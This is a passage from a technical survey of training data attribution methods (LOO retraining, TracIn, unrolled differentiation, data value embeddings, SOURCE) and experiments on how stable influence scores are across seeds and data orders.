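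| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3.43 | 43,000 | 183,000 |
| QNLI | 50,000 | 0.19 | 2,400 | 10,000 |
| WikiText-2 | 4,656 | 0.39 | 450 | 1,900 |

These estimates are probably too low for a typical example. Some of the variation between subsets comes from combinations of examples, which the additive model wrongly attributes to single examples. An example's effect also tends to be smaller in the full dataset than in a random half, though the noise may shrink as well. The most influential examples, however, can have effects much larger than typical. Detecting an effect ten times as large takes a hundredth as many runs, or about 3,400 per arm on CIFAR-10.

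The concrete experiment needed far fewer runs. If its correlation reached 0.9 with 300 seeds, and the predictions were otherwise perfect, the single-example ratio was about 70. If the *LoRIF* experiment had the same ratio as WikiText-2, its 50 seeds would have limited even a perfect method to a correlation of about 0.32. The observed correlation of 0.40 exceeds this limit, which is possible because the training set was less than a quarter of the size and the researchers had turned off dropout. The actual limit was still probably well below 1, so the LoRIF and LoGRA estimates may be more accurate than their correlations suggest.

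A low correlation with LOO retraining can therefore be a sign of noise, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue, but averaging the noise away is realistic only for small datasets. For an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, testing an estimator on the removal of 50 typical images would take about nine million runs.

### Removing every example with a property

Removing a group of examples chosen for their content can have an effect large enough to see in a single pair of runs. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type language models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each of four grammatical phenomena, they trained one model on the full text and another on the same text without the sentences containing that phenomenon. They then tested whether each model gave a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an incorrect variant.

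The effect was largest for words such as "anymore" and "ever," which normally need a negation or something similar in the sentence. With 5.6 billion training tokens, the full model chose correctly in 86% of cases and the filtered model in 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The drop was 27 percentage points with 1.3 billion tokens, and about 15 points in the two smallest models. For a rule about word order in questions, filtering lowered accuracy by 14 points in the largest model.

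Sindlinger and colleagues used one seed for each amount of text, and the two models in a pair saw their data in different orders, so they did not measure training noise directly. The largest drop is still hard to attribute to chance, because accuracy fell at all four sizes and the standard error from the choice of test sentences is about 6 points with 100 test pairs. Small differences are less certain. For example, removing the sentences relevant to reflexive pronouns such as "himself" from the smallest training set appeared to raise accuracy on those pronouns by 3.6 points.

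The researchers then checked whether influence functions, applied to the full model, would identify the sentences whose removal had mattered. They ranked the training sentences by each one's influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. Sentences such as "There are few cars" were the easiest phenomenon, with up to 86% of the top ten coming from the removed group. The share was at most 51% for negation-dependent words and for questions, and at most 30% for reflexive pronouns. A keyword search found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time.

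Many of the other highly ranked sentences were also relevant. For example, a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee can help a model learn that a boy hurts "himself," not "herself." Counting only the removed sentences as influential is therefore too strict. The experiment also doesn't show how much any one sentence contributed, since the researchers removed the whole group at once.

Removing sentences had a weaker effect on facts. For each fact the full model had learned, the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both halves, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two, unless that name was very common. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the text fell by 3.7 points in a general collection and 3.2 points in Wikipedia.

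These small net changes combine much larger losses and gains. In the general collection, the full model answered correctly on about 113 of the 601 supported facts. The filtered model lost 52 of those but gained about 30 that the full model had missed. On Wikipedia, the filtered model lost 261 facts and gained about 160. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the loss of competing answers, because a model trained on less text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Training noise could also have produced some of the gains, and if so, it probably produced some of the losses as well.

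This matters for their test of influence functions, which used only facts that the full model knew and the filtered model did not. Of the top ten sentences for these facts, at most 35% mentioned both halves of the fact in the general collection, and at most 26% did in Wikipedia. Some of the facts may have passed the selection because of chance differences between the two runs rather than the removed sentences. Training a second model on the full text with a new seed would show how many facts a model gains and loses when nothing has been removed.

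## How trajectory-based influence is computed

Trajectory-based measures use the saved weights of a single training run to compute what an example's updates contributed to the final model. TracIn, the simplest, uses only the steps that included the example. Methods based on trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO) also track the effect of each update through the rest of the run.

### TracIn

Suppose a network trains on one example at a time, and we record the loss on a test example after every step. We can then assign each change in that loss to the training example that caused it. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, define the ideal TracIn score of an example as the total fall in test loss over the steps that used it:

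$$\mathrm{TracIn}_{\text{ideal}}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{t:\,z_t = z} \big[\ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t) - \ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta_{t+1})\big]$$

Here is an invented run of four steps that starts with a test loss of 2.0.

| Step | Example used | Test loss after the step | Fall in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | B | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 | A | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | C | 1.4 | 0.1 |

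Example A scores 0.6, B scores −0.1 and C scores 0.1. The scores add up to 0.6, the amount the test loss fell during training. Ideal TracIn scores add up to the drop in test loss in any run, but LOO scores generally do not.

The ideal version is impractical because it requires choosing the test example before training starts. Real training also uses batches. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that training on one example at a time would be far too slow, and that assigning a batch's whole effect to each of its members would not distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones.

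An approximation solves the problem with batches. When a step is small, the change in test loss is roughly the test gradient multiplied by the change in the weights. That change is a sum of the examples' gradients, so the fall in test loss splits into one term for each example in the batch:

$$\eta_t\, \nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)\cdot\nabla \ell(z,\theta_t)$$

If the training software averages the gradients in a batch instead of adding them, each term also has to be divided by the batch size. The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, in which case a step that reduces the loss on the training example also reduces it on the test example. Garima and colleagues checked the approximation on a classifier of handwritten digits and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in test loss over single steps.

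Calculating these terms for every step would still mean replaying the whole run. The practical version, TracInCP, uses only the saved checkpoints $\theta_{t_1}, \dots, \theta_{t_k}$:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(z,\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta_{t_i})$$

This formula treats every example as if the run had used it once per checkpoint, at exactly the checkpoint's weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy for a related score, which is how far an example's update moves the weights towards their final values. In a language model with 70 million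 weights, the correlation between exact scores and scores calculated from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart was 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, 0.81 just after step 10,000, and 0.95 just after step 100,000. TracInCP probably has the same weakness early in training, when the weights change quickly between checkpoints.

The choice of checkpoints affects the scores too. Garima and colleagues recommend taking them while the loss is falling steadily, because the gradients are tiny once training has converged. When they looked for mislabeled images in CIFAR-10 by scoring each image's influence on itself, they found more mislabeled deer and frogs with the checkpoint from epoch 30 and more mislabeled trucks with the one from epoch 150.

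TracIn does not account for how later training steps change an example's effect. If an example reduces the test loss at step 100, its TracIn score includes the full reduction even if the rest of training would have brought the loss down anyway. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage when the training data contain near-copies, which LOO influence undervalues. TracIn describes how the loss fell during training but does not estimate what the final model would have been like without the example.

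### Following an effect to the end of the run

TSLOO does concern the final model. Take a recorded run of $T$ steps and drop example $z$ from the batch at step $s$. Keep the starting weights and all the other batches the same, and continue to the end. If the altered run ends at the weights $\theta'_T$, Wang and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{TSLOO}^{(s)}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta'_T) - \ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta_T)$$

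A positive value means that using the example at step $s$ helped. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) introduced the idea in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. They drop the example from every batch that contains it, instead of just one, and call the resulting difference in the weights SGD-influence, after stochastic gradient descent.

Calculating TSLOO exactly takes a replay for every use of every example. Hara and colleagues avoid the replays by estimating how the gap between the two runs develops:

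1. At step $s$, the original run subtracts $\eta_s \nabla \ell(z,\theta_s)$ from the weights because of example $z$. The altered run does not, so afterwards the gap between the two sets of weights is $\delta_{s+1} = \eta_s \nabla \ell(z,\theta_s)$.
2. At each later step $k$, both runs use the same batch. Their gradients differ only because their weights differ. For a small gap, the difference in gradients is about $H_k\delta_k$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on that batch. The gap therefore becomes $\delta_{k+1} \approx (I-\eta_k H_k)\,\delta_k$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With a single weight, this is the same rule that describes how paired runs drift apart or come together.
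3. After the last step, the change in test loss is about $\nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta_T)\cdot\delta_T$.

Putting the steps together gives

$$\mathrm{TSLOO}^{(s)} \approx \eta_s\, \nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta_T)^{\top} \Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\Big] \nabla \ell(z,\theta_s)$$

with the factors for later steps on the left. Researchers call this calculation unrolled differentiation, or unrolling, because it differentiates the final weights through the whole sequence of updates.

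Suppose a model has one weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2. The training example has a gradient of 0.5, and the test example has a gradient of 0.3 at the end of the run. Removing the training example from one step leaves the weight $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ higher after that step. If that was the last step, removal raises the test loss by $0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.015$. If three steps followed, each multiplies the gap by $1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.8$, so the loss rises by $0.015 \times 0.8^3 = 0.00768$. With a curvature of −2, each later step would multiply the gap by 1.2, and the loss would rise by 0.0259. If the test gradient stayed at 0.3 during training, TracIn would give 0.015 in all three cases.

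Carrying a separate gap forward for every training example would take far too long. Hara and colleagues instead work backward from the final test gradient, multiplying it by one factor at a time. At each step, they take the dot product of the result with the gradient of each example in that batch to get the example's score. If the run used an example several times, they add up its scores. One backward pass therefore scores the entire training set for one test example. The pass doesn't need the full Hessian, because software can calculate the product of a Hessian and a vector directly. But it does need the weights from every step, which take up a lot of storage for a large model.

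On training sets of 200 examples, Kendall's tau between the estimates and the results of actual replays was 0.93 to 0.95 for logistic regression and 0.45 to 0.75 for small neural networks. Influence functions did worse on every dataset, with 0.70 to 0.85 for logistic regression and 0.27 to 0.54 for the neural networks.

The lower agreement in neural networks is unsurprising, since the derivation assumes the gap stays small throughout the run. For non-convex losses, Hara and colleagues prove an error bound that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that does not depend on run length, but it requires the learning rate to shrink during training and to start lower in longer runs.

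To save storage, Hara and colleagues also tried following only the last epoch. This worked about as well as following the full run for finding harmful images to delete, but relying on it for other purposes would be risky. Xu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, apply the same calculation to any chosen stretch of training. They report that examples' influence early in a run correlates only weakly with their influence late in the run.

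### Data value embedding

The backward pass has to start again for each new test example. Wang and colleagues avoid this by separating out the part of the formula that doesn't involve the test example. They call it the data value embedding of $z$:

$$e_s(z) = \eta_s\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\Big]\nabla \ell(z,\theta_s)$$

This vector estimates how the final weights would have changed if the run had skipped the example at step $s$. Once it is stored, scoring the example against any test example takes one dot product.

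To calculate the embeddings efficiently, they replace each batch Hessian with the Gauss–Newton approximation, which here is a sum over the batch of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose. A run with two steps and one example per step shows why this helps. If the examples have gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, the embedding of the last one is $e_2 = \eta_2 g_2$. The embedding of the earlier one is

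$$e_1 = \eta_1\,(I-\eta_2\, g_2 g_2^{\top})\,g_1 = \eta_1 g_1 - \eta_1\,(g_2\cdot g_1)\,e_2$$

so the Hessian has disappeared, and $e_1$ depends only on gradients and on the embedding that came after it. In a longer run, the calculation starts at the last step and works backward, subtracting one such term for every later example:

$$e_s(z) = \eta_s\nabla \ell(z,\theta_s) - \eta_s\sum_{t=s+1}^{T-1}\sum_{z'\in B_t}\big(\nabla \ell(z',\theta_t)\cdot\nabla \ell(z,\theta_s)\big)\,e_t(z')$$

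The formula also shows how later data reduce an example's influence. Suppose the two examples are near-copies with the same gradient $g$, with squared length 4, and the learning rate is 0.1. The later copy has the embedding $0.1g$ and the earlier one has $0.1g - 0.1 \times 4 \times 0.1g = 0.06g$. The earlier copy has less influence because the model learns the same thing from the later one. If nothing similar had followed it, its embedding would also have been $0.1g$.

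An embedding has as many entries as the model has weights, so Wang and colleagues compress the gradients with random projections and treat each layer separately. They tested the method on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, after training it on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. Computing the embeddings took less than 1 gigabyte of graphics memory and ran at 668 examples per second. LoGRA, the influence-function method in the *LoRIF* experiments, took 64 gigabytes and ran at 42 examples per second. The embeddings require saving compressed gradients during training, so adding them to a finished run means replaying it. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, which the researchers use as a stand-in for Adam, the adaptive optimizer common in language-model training. AdamW-influence and *MAGIC* handle adaptive optimizers directly.

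In the Pythia run, an example's average influence on the final model depended on when the model trained on it, even after adjusting for the learning rate. Influence was very high briefly at the start, then low for a long time, then rose gradually until the end. Wang and colleagues attribute the early peak to the large gradients at the start of training. Later, gradients change slowly, and earlier examples have more steps after them to weaken their effect.

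To test whether the timing matters in practice, they trained models on batches chosen for their similarity to a validation set. Choosing batches this way only in the early and late periods, which together made up less than half the run, improved the model almost as much as doing it throughout. Doing it only in the first 4% of the run gave about half the improvement. These results support the broad pattern for whole batches, but the experiment didn't test the scores of individual examples.

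Nishida and colleagues found a different pattern with their own measure. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, examples moved the weights towards their final values most strongly at around step 40,000 of 143,000, and less at the beginning and end. Both results can be true because an early update can have a large effect on the final loss without moving the weights directly towards their final values.

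### SOURCE

Even a perfect TSLOO calculation describes only one run. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, call the effect in any single run potentially "noisy and idiosyncratic." Their method, SOURCE, estimates the average effect over all possible batch orders, given the same starting weights. Unrolling many runs and averaging the results would take too much storage and computation, so they use a statistical summary of one run.

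SOURCE divides the run into a few segments, typically three. Within each segment, it treats the gradients and Hessians as random draws from a distribution that doesn't change. A handful of checkpoints is then enough to estimate their averages. Each segment has two roles, which are easiest to describe for one direction in the space of weights. Let $\sigma$ be the average curvature in that direction, $\eta$ the average learning rate, $K$ the number of steps in the segment, $\bar g$ the example's average gradient and $n$ the number of training examples, and assume that each update averages the gradients in its batch. The segment multiplies any gap left by earlier segments by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$, and it adds a new gap of

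$$\frac{\bar g}{n}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

SOURCE computes the example's score by carrying the gap from each segment forward to the end of the run, adding the resulting gaps, and taking the dot product of the sum with the final test gradient.

The fraction on the right connects TracIn with influence functions. The table compares the multipliers that different methods apply to $\bar g/n$ for a segment of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

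| Curvature $\sigma$ | No decay, as in TracIn: $\eta K$ | SOURCE, one segment | Influence function: $1/\sigma$ | Influence function with damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 9.1 |

In the steep direction, later steps quickly erase each update, so SOURCE matches the influence function. In the nearly flat direction, updates accumulate, and SOURCE gives almost the same result as adding them up without decay. The plain influence function gives a far larger number there because it assumes training continues until the weights settle, which would take thousands of steps. Damping of $1/(\eta K)$ corrects most of this error. Bae and colleagues therefore describe damped influence functions as approximately a special case of SOURCE with a single segment, except that they use the final gradients and Hessian instead of averages.

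The main test of SOURCE used the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on regression, image classification, text classification and language modeling, with networks of up to 120 million weights. The researchers drew 100 random subsets of each training set and retrained 5 to 100 times on each one. They compared SOURCE, using six checkpoints in three segments, with TracIn, TRAK, influence functions and a measure of similarity between the network's internal representations. SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task when scores were calculated from one training run, and on every task except CIFAR-10 when scores were averaged over ten runs.

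SOURCE's advantage was larger in two settings that violate the assumptions behind influence functions. When a network was trained for only three epochs on data with many wrong labels, SOURCE did best, and TracIn did better than influence functions. SOURCE also did best when a network was trained on one dataset and then on another, and the task was to estimate how the first dataset affected the final model. In these settings, SOURCE scores from a single run were usually better than the other methods' scores averaged over ten runs.

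The LDS compares predictions with outputs averaged over seeds, so these results concern expected influence, not the effect in one recorded run. They also concern groups of examples, and the correlations fell sharply for every method when the researchers removed only one example instead of half the data. With six checkpoints, SOURCE requires about six times as much computation as influence functions. Averaging the weights within each segment reduces this to about three times.

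### Why these scores can vary less than LOO scores

Let $f(w,\xi)$ be the test loss after a run with seed $\xi$ in which every update multiplies the example's gradient by $w$. Normal training has $w=1$, and removal means $w=0$. A LOO measurement with unrelated seeds and an estimate from unrolling are then

$$\text{LOO: } f(0,\xi') - f(1,\xi) \qquad\qquad \text{unrolling: } -\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}(1,\xi)$$

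The LOO measurement contains the training noise of two runs, while the derivative compares a run with a very slightly altered version of itself. Anything the seed adds to the loss of both versions therefore cancels, and the only noise left is the variation between seeds in how sensitive the run is to the example.

In the earlier illustration, with training noise of 0.1, detecting an effect of 0.001 took 80,000 LOO runs in each arm. If the derivative has the right average and a standard deviation of 0.0005 (an invented figure), unrolling a single run reaches the same threshold of two standard errors. The main difference is that the noise in a LOO score depends on the spread of the model's outputs, which can be hundreds of times larger than the effect, while the noise in a derivative tends to be proportional to the effect.

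The derivative is computed along a single recorded run, so there is no second run to diverge from it. Retraining lacks this advantage even with a fixed seed, because paired runs can diverge after a tiny change.

The derivative can still be very noisy if the run passes through regions where the loss curves downward. Each factor $I-\eta_k H_k$ then enlarges the gap in some directions, and a product of thousands of such factors can become enormous. Its size would depend on which of these regions the run crossed. Data value embedding and SOURCE avoid this because the Gauss–Newton approximation has no negative curvature, so with a low enough learning rate the factors cannot enlarge a gap. This makes the scores steadier, but some of that stability comes from leaving out the amplification that removing an example can cause in a real run.

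Adding up several checkpoints reduces the noise further, because chance variation in one checkpoint's gradients partly cancels variation in another's. If the terms from $k$ checkpoints have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

times that of a single term. With six checkpoints and a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation falls to 65% of its value for one checkpoint. If the terms were independent, it would fall to 41%, but checkpoints from the same run share starting weights and much of their history.

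TracInCP removes another source of variation by ignoring when the run used each example. Garima and colleagues suggest that this makes it, in a sense, better than the ideal version, because another run would use the examples in a different order.

### What still varies from run to run

A new seed changes the order of the data, and order alone can change a TSLOO score considerably. In the one-weight case, the same example with the same gradient had an effect of 0.015 when it came last and 0.00768 when three steps followed it.

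The gradients also change. If a different order puts several similar examples first, the model already fits this example when it trains on it. The example's gradient might then be 0.1 instead of 0.5, which would reduce the effect from 0.015 to 0.003. Different starting weights can also make the network represent the data differently, so two examples with similar gradients in one run may have less similar gradients in another.

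Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for three epochs and used a copy of one training passage, about a military video game, as the test example. After the second and third epochs, that passage had the highest influence score. After the first epoch, a passage about the history of war scored higher, because the run had used the video-game passage during the long period of low influence. A different shuffle could have put it in a period of higher influence.

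The SOURCE experiments also suggest that scores from a single run are quite noisy. Averaging over ten runs substantially raised the LDS for SOURCE, TRAK and influence functions, which would not happen if every run gave the same scores. Measuring this variation for a particular method requires repeated training with new seeds, as in *f-INE*.

### From one use in one run to expected influence

As Ilyas and Engstrom noted, averaging single-run effects over many seeds gives the expected effect. This is because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages:

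$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[f(0,\xi)-f(1,\xi)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[f(0,\xi)\big]-\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[f(1,\xi)\big]$$

The right-hand side is expected influence. Averaging the derivatives approximates it well only if removing the example has a nearly linear effect.

This equation requires removing every use of the example, while TSLOO removes only one. In a single-epoch run, training uses each example only once, so the difference nearly disappears. TSLOO still leaves a gap in one batch, while training on a smaller dataset normally changes the later batches too.

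In a run of many epochs, the difference can be large. Suppose only one training example affects a weight. The weight starts at a distance of 1 from the value that fits the example, and each use of the example halves the distance. After five epochs the distance is $1/32$, or about 0.031. If the run had skipped one use, the distance would be $1/16$, so each use has an effect of about 0.031, and the five effects add up to 0.156. But without the example, the weight would never have moved, and the distance would still be 1. Removing all five uses therefore has a true effect of 0.969, about six times the sum.

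The sum is too low because each of the five calculations assumes that the other four uses still happen and make up for most of the missing one. The ideal version of TracIn would give the correct answer here because it credits the example with all the progress made in the steps that use it. Its answer would be too high if the model could have learned the same thing from other examples.

Such large errors are most likely for examples that a network memorizes over many epochs. In shorter runs, adding up the estimated effects of each use can work well. Wang and colleagues trained a small digit classifier for three epochs and compared their estimates with replays of the training. The rank correlation was high both when they removed an example from the last epoch alone and when they removed it from all three. Influence functions correlated very weakly with the replays and gave an example the same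 score in both cases.

### When unrolling approaches influence functions

Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved in 2025 that unrolling and influence functions converge under certain conditions as training continues. They track a vector $r_t$, called the response, which is the sensitivity of the model's weights at step $t$ to reducing the weight of one training example. Each step multiplies the response by $I-\eta_t H_t$, as before, and adds a new contribution if the batch contains the example.

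The one-weight case shows where this leads. Suppose the model has settled near a minimum, where the curvature is 2 and the example's gradient stays at 0.5, and every step includes the example. With a learning rate of 0.1, the response follows

$$r_{t+1} = 0.8\,r_t + 0.05$$

Starting from zero, it reaches 0.122 after three steps and 0.247 after twenty, and it approaches 0.25. That limit is the gradient divided by the curvature, $0.5/2$, which is the influence-function formula without the factor $1/n$. The influence function is thus the sum of the effects of infinitely many uses, with earlier uses having weaker effects because more steps have followed them.

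The theorem extends this to neural networks, without requiring a convex loss or a single minimum. Its main conditions are these:

- The loss is smooth, and the weights and the response stay bounded during training.
- The learning rate falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the sum of all the learning rates is infinite. A rate proportional to $1/t$ would qualify.
- The run approaches a local minimum, or a connected set of minima, quickly enough.
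- At these minima, the curvature in any direction is either zero or above some fixed positive value, and the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions.

One part of the response then converges to the influence function at the minimum that the run approaches. The other part lies entirely in the flat directions, depends on the history of the run, and may never converge. If the run instead converges to a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some directions, the response is likely to grow without limit.

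On the concrete data, the two methods' predictions largely agreed late in training, and they agreed more closely with lower learning rates. The part in the flat directions had almost no effect on the predictions, because the model's outputs barely changed in those directions.

The theorem helps explain why influence functions can work in neural networks, but their scores can still differ between runs because different seeds can lead training toward different minima, each with its own gradients and curvature. The theorem also doesn't cover a language model trained for a single epoch. The proof relies on training drawing each example repeatedly, so that new contributions replace earlier ones as later steps shrink them. In a single epoch, each example contributes once, and how much of that contribution remains depends on when the example was used.

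## Experiments comparing stability across seeds and data orders

Several groups of researchers have measured how much influence scores vary between runs by training a network several times on the same data and scoring the same examples each time. In the earliest of these comparisons, scores from the practical checkpoint version of TracIn were far more consistent across runs than LOO influence scores. Scores from the ideal version, which follows the actual training steps, were inconsistent when the data order changed.

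### Two easy image tasks

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small image classifiers on two tasks. One was to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images from MNIST. The other was to tell handwritten As from Bs, using about 800 training images from CoMNIST. Each task had 200 test images, and the networks were 95–100% accurate.

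They trained four networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each test image, they scored every training image with each network and compared the scores across all six pairs of networks. For each pair, they calculated the Pearson correlation, the rank correlation, and the overlap between the two networks' top-scoring 10% of training images. Unrelated scores would overlap by 10%. They then repeated the experiment with the same starting weights and different data orders. For LOO, the retrained network always had the same starting weights as the original.

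The experiments also included three methods that need only the final network. The gradient dot product is TracIn with a single checkpoint, and the gradient cosine is the same product with both gradients scaled to unit length. Representer point selection splits the network's output into one contribution per training example, using the similarity between examples in the last hidden layer. The table gives the results for the digits.

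| Score | New weights: Pearson | Rank | Top-10% overlap | New order: Pearson | Rank | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 0.043 | 0.037 | 18.8% | 0.112 | 0.046 | 16.6% |
| Influence function | 0.023 | 0.014 | 26.1% | 0.071 | 0.066 | 32.8% |
| Ideal TracIn | 0.574 | 0.693 | 55.3% | 0.354 | 0.432 | 19.0% |
| Checkpoint TracIn | 0.782 | 0.830 | 55.8% | 0.849 | 0.954 | 78.6% |
| Representer points | 0.862 | 0.906 | 62.5% | 0.972 | 0.982 | 84.1% |
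| Gradient dot product | 0.782 | 0.664 | 59.1% | 0.933 | 0.774 | 81.6% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.955 | 0.867 | 55.4% | 0.976 | 0.956 | 71.2% |

LOO scores barely repeated between runs. Checkpoint TracIn scores were much more stable with new starting weights, and more stable still with a new data order. Ideal TracIn was less stable with a new data order than with new starting weights. When the data order changed, its top 10% overlapped by only 19%, hardly more than LOO's. The pattern was the same on the letters data, where the overlaps with a new data order were 22% for ideal TracIn, 70% for checkpoint TracIn and 10% for LOO.

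Karthikeyan and Søgaard expected this difference, because checkpoint TracIn does not account for when the run used each image. Part of its stability therefore comes from leaving out something that differed between the runs.

The influence function's overlap of 26–33% is surprising given that its correlations are near zero. Unstable signs in the scores could explain this. If half of the comparisons gave identical rankings and the other half gave exactly reversed ones, the average correlation would be 0 but the average overlap would be 50%. Karthikeyan and Søgaard used the exact inverse of the Hessian and found that small changes in damping changed the scores a lot.

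### Agreement at the top of the list

Checkpoint TracIn looks more stable when measured by correlation than by overlap. With new starting weights, its rank correlation was 0.83, but 44% of the top images changed. The gap was wider for gradient cosine on the letters, where the Pearson correlation was 0.963 and the rank correlation was 0.824, but the overlap was only 35%.

In a task with two classes, a high correlation may show little more than that the score separates the classes. Suppose a score ranks all training images of the test image's class above all images of the other class, but orders the images within each class at random. If the classes are equally large, two such rankings have a rank correlation of 0.75. Their top 10% overlap by only 20%, because each top 10% is a random fifth of the same class.

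The figure that matters depends on how the scores are used. Someone who adds up the scores of thousands of examples to predict the effect of removing them needs the scores to be right overall. An auditor who reads the ten highest-scoring examples needs the top of the list to stay the same, and errors there are common because the top scores are often close together.

The same thing happens in the regression that *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* fits to 75 internal features of a language model. The lists of weights from different samples of 2,000 prompts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but only 11 to 14 of the 20 most heavily weighted features were the same.

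### What averaging achieves

*Measured or Real?* (2026) defines the reliability of a score computed from trained models as the share of the differences between examples that would reappear after retraining with a new seed. The correlation between two repeated measurements estimates this share, so the reliability of LOO on the digits was about 0.04 with new starting weights.

As with the linear datamodeling score, noise limits how well any method can appear to do. A method that predicted each image's average LOO effect perfectly would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.043}$, or 0.21, with the scores from one run. Charles Spearman's 1904 correction, which *Measured or Real?* examines, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. But when a reliability is this close to zero, a small error in estimating it can greatly change the result.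 If the true reliability were 0.02 instead of 0.04, the corrected correlation would be about 40% higher.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend averaging the scores over many networks instead. They compared the averages from two separate sets of 20 networks, each network with its own starting weights and data order. For checkpoint TracIn on the digits, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.81 for single networks to 0.94 for the averages, and the top-10% overlap rose from 62% to 82%.

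LOO scores were still much less repeatable than that after averaging. Their Pearson correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.60 on the digits, and their overlap from 17% to 26%. If all the scores were equally noisy, averaging $R$ runs would raise a correlation of $r$ to

$$\frac{Rr}{1+(R-1)r}$$

which is 0.86 for $R=20$ and $r=0.24$. The shortfall may mean that a few runs with extreme scores dominated the averages. It is also possible that LOO scores were already repeatable for some test images and almost pure noise for the rest, in which case averaging 20 runs would help neither group much. On the letters, the LOO correlation was still 0.007 after averaging. Scoring 1,000 images by LOO in 20 networks takes about 20,000 training runs, so even that much work left most of the noise in place.

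Averaging did not always help ideal TracIn either. On the digits, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.67, but the overlap fell from 22% to 19%.

### Finding poisoned images

Karthikeyan and Søgaard also tested whether the scores were useful. They added a small mark to 100 training images of the digit 0 and relabeled them as 1s, so that the networks would learn to classify any marked 0 as a 1. They marked 100 test images in the same way. A useful score should assign more influence on these test images to the poisoned training images than to clean ones. They repeated the test with marked letters.

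They averaged the scores over 20 networks and compared the mean for the poisoned images with the means for the clean images of each class. All the averaged scores they tested passed on the digits, but only ideal TracIn, checkpoint TracIn and gradient cosine passed on the letters. Representer point selection failed on the letters although the top 10% of its averaged scores overlapped by 83% between sets of networks, while ideal TracIn passed with an overlap of 38%.

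Karthikeyan and Søgaard write that the most stable methods, representer points and the two gradient heuristics, did worst on poisoning. This claim is too strong, since gradient cosine, one of those heuristics, was among the three methods that worked on both tasks. Still, the results with the letters show that a score can be highly repeatable and consistently miss what matters.

A method can score low on this test and still estimate LOO influence accurately. The 100 marked images are largely redundant, so an accurate LOO score for any one of them may be close to zero, while TracIn can still assign influence to each. The test also compares group averages, which can differ clearly even when the ranking of individual images is unstable.

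### Whether an effect differs from zero

Nguyen and colleagues tested each pair of training and test images separately. They used 150 training and 900 test images of three digits (135,000 pairs), and 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10 (250,000 pairs). For each comparison, they trained ten networks with the training image and ten without it. They kept the weights from the last five epochs of every run, which gave them 50 sets of weights with the image and 50 without it.

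They then calculated a p-value for each pair, which is the probability of getting an average effect at least as far from zero as the one measured if the true average were zero. Effects that are large compared with the noise have p-values near 0. The table gives the mean p-value over all pairs for a network with two convolutional layers.

| Data | What varied | LOO | Influence function | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
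|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| Digits | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Starting weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.623 instead of 0.487 for LOO with new batch orders on CIFAR-10.)

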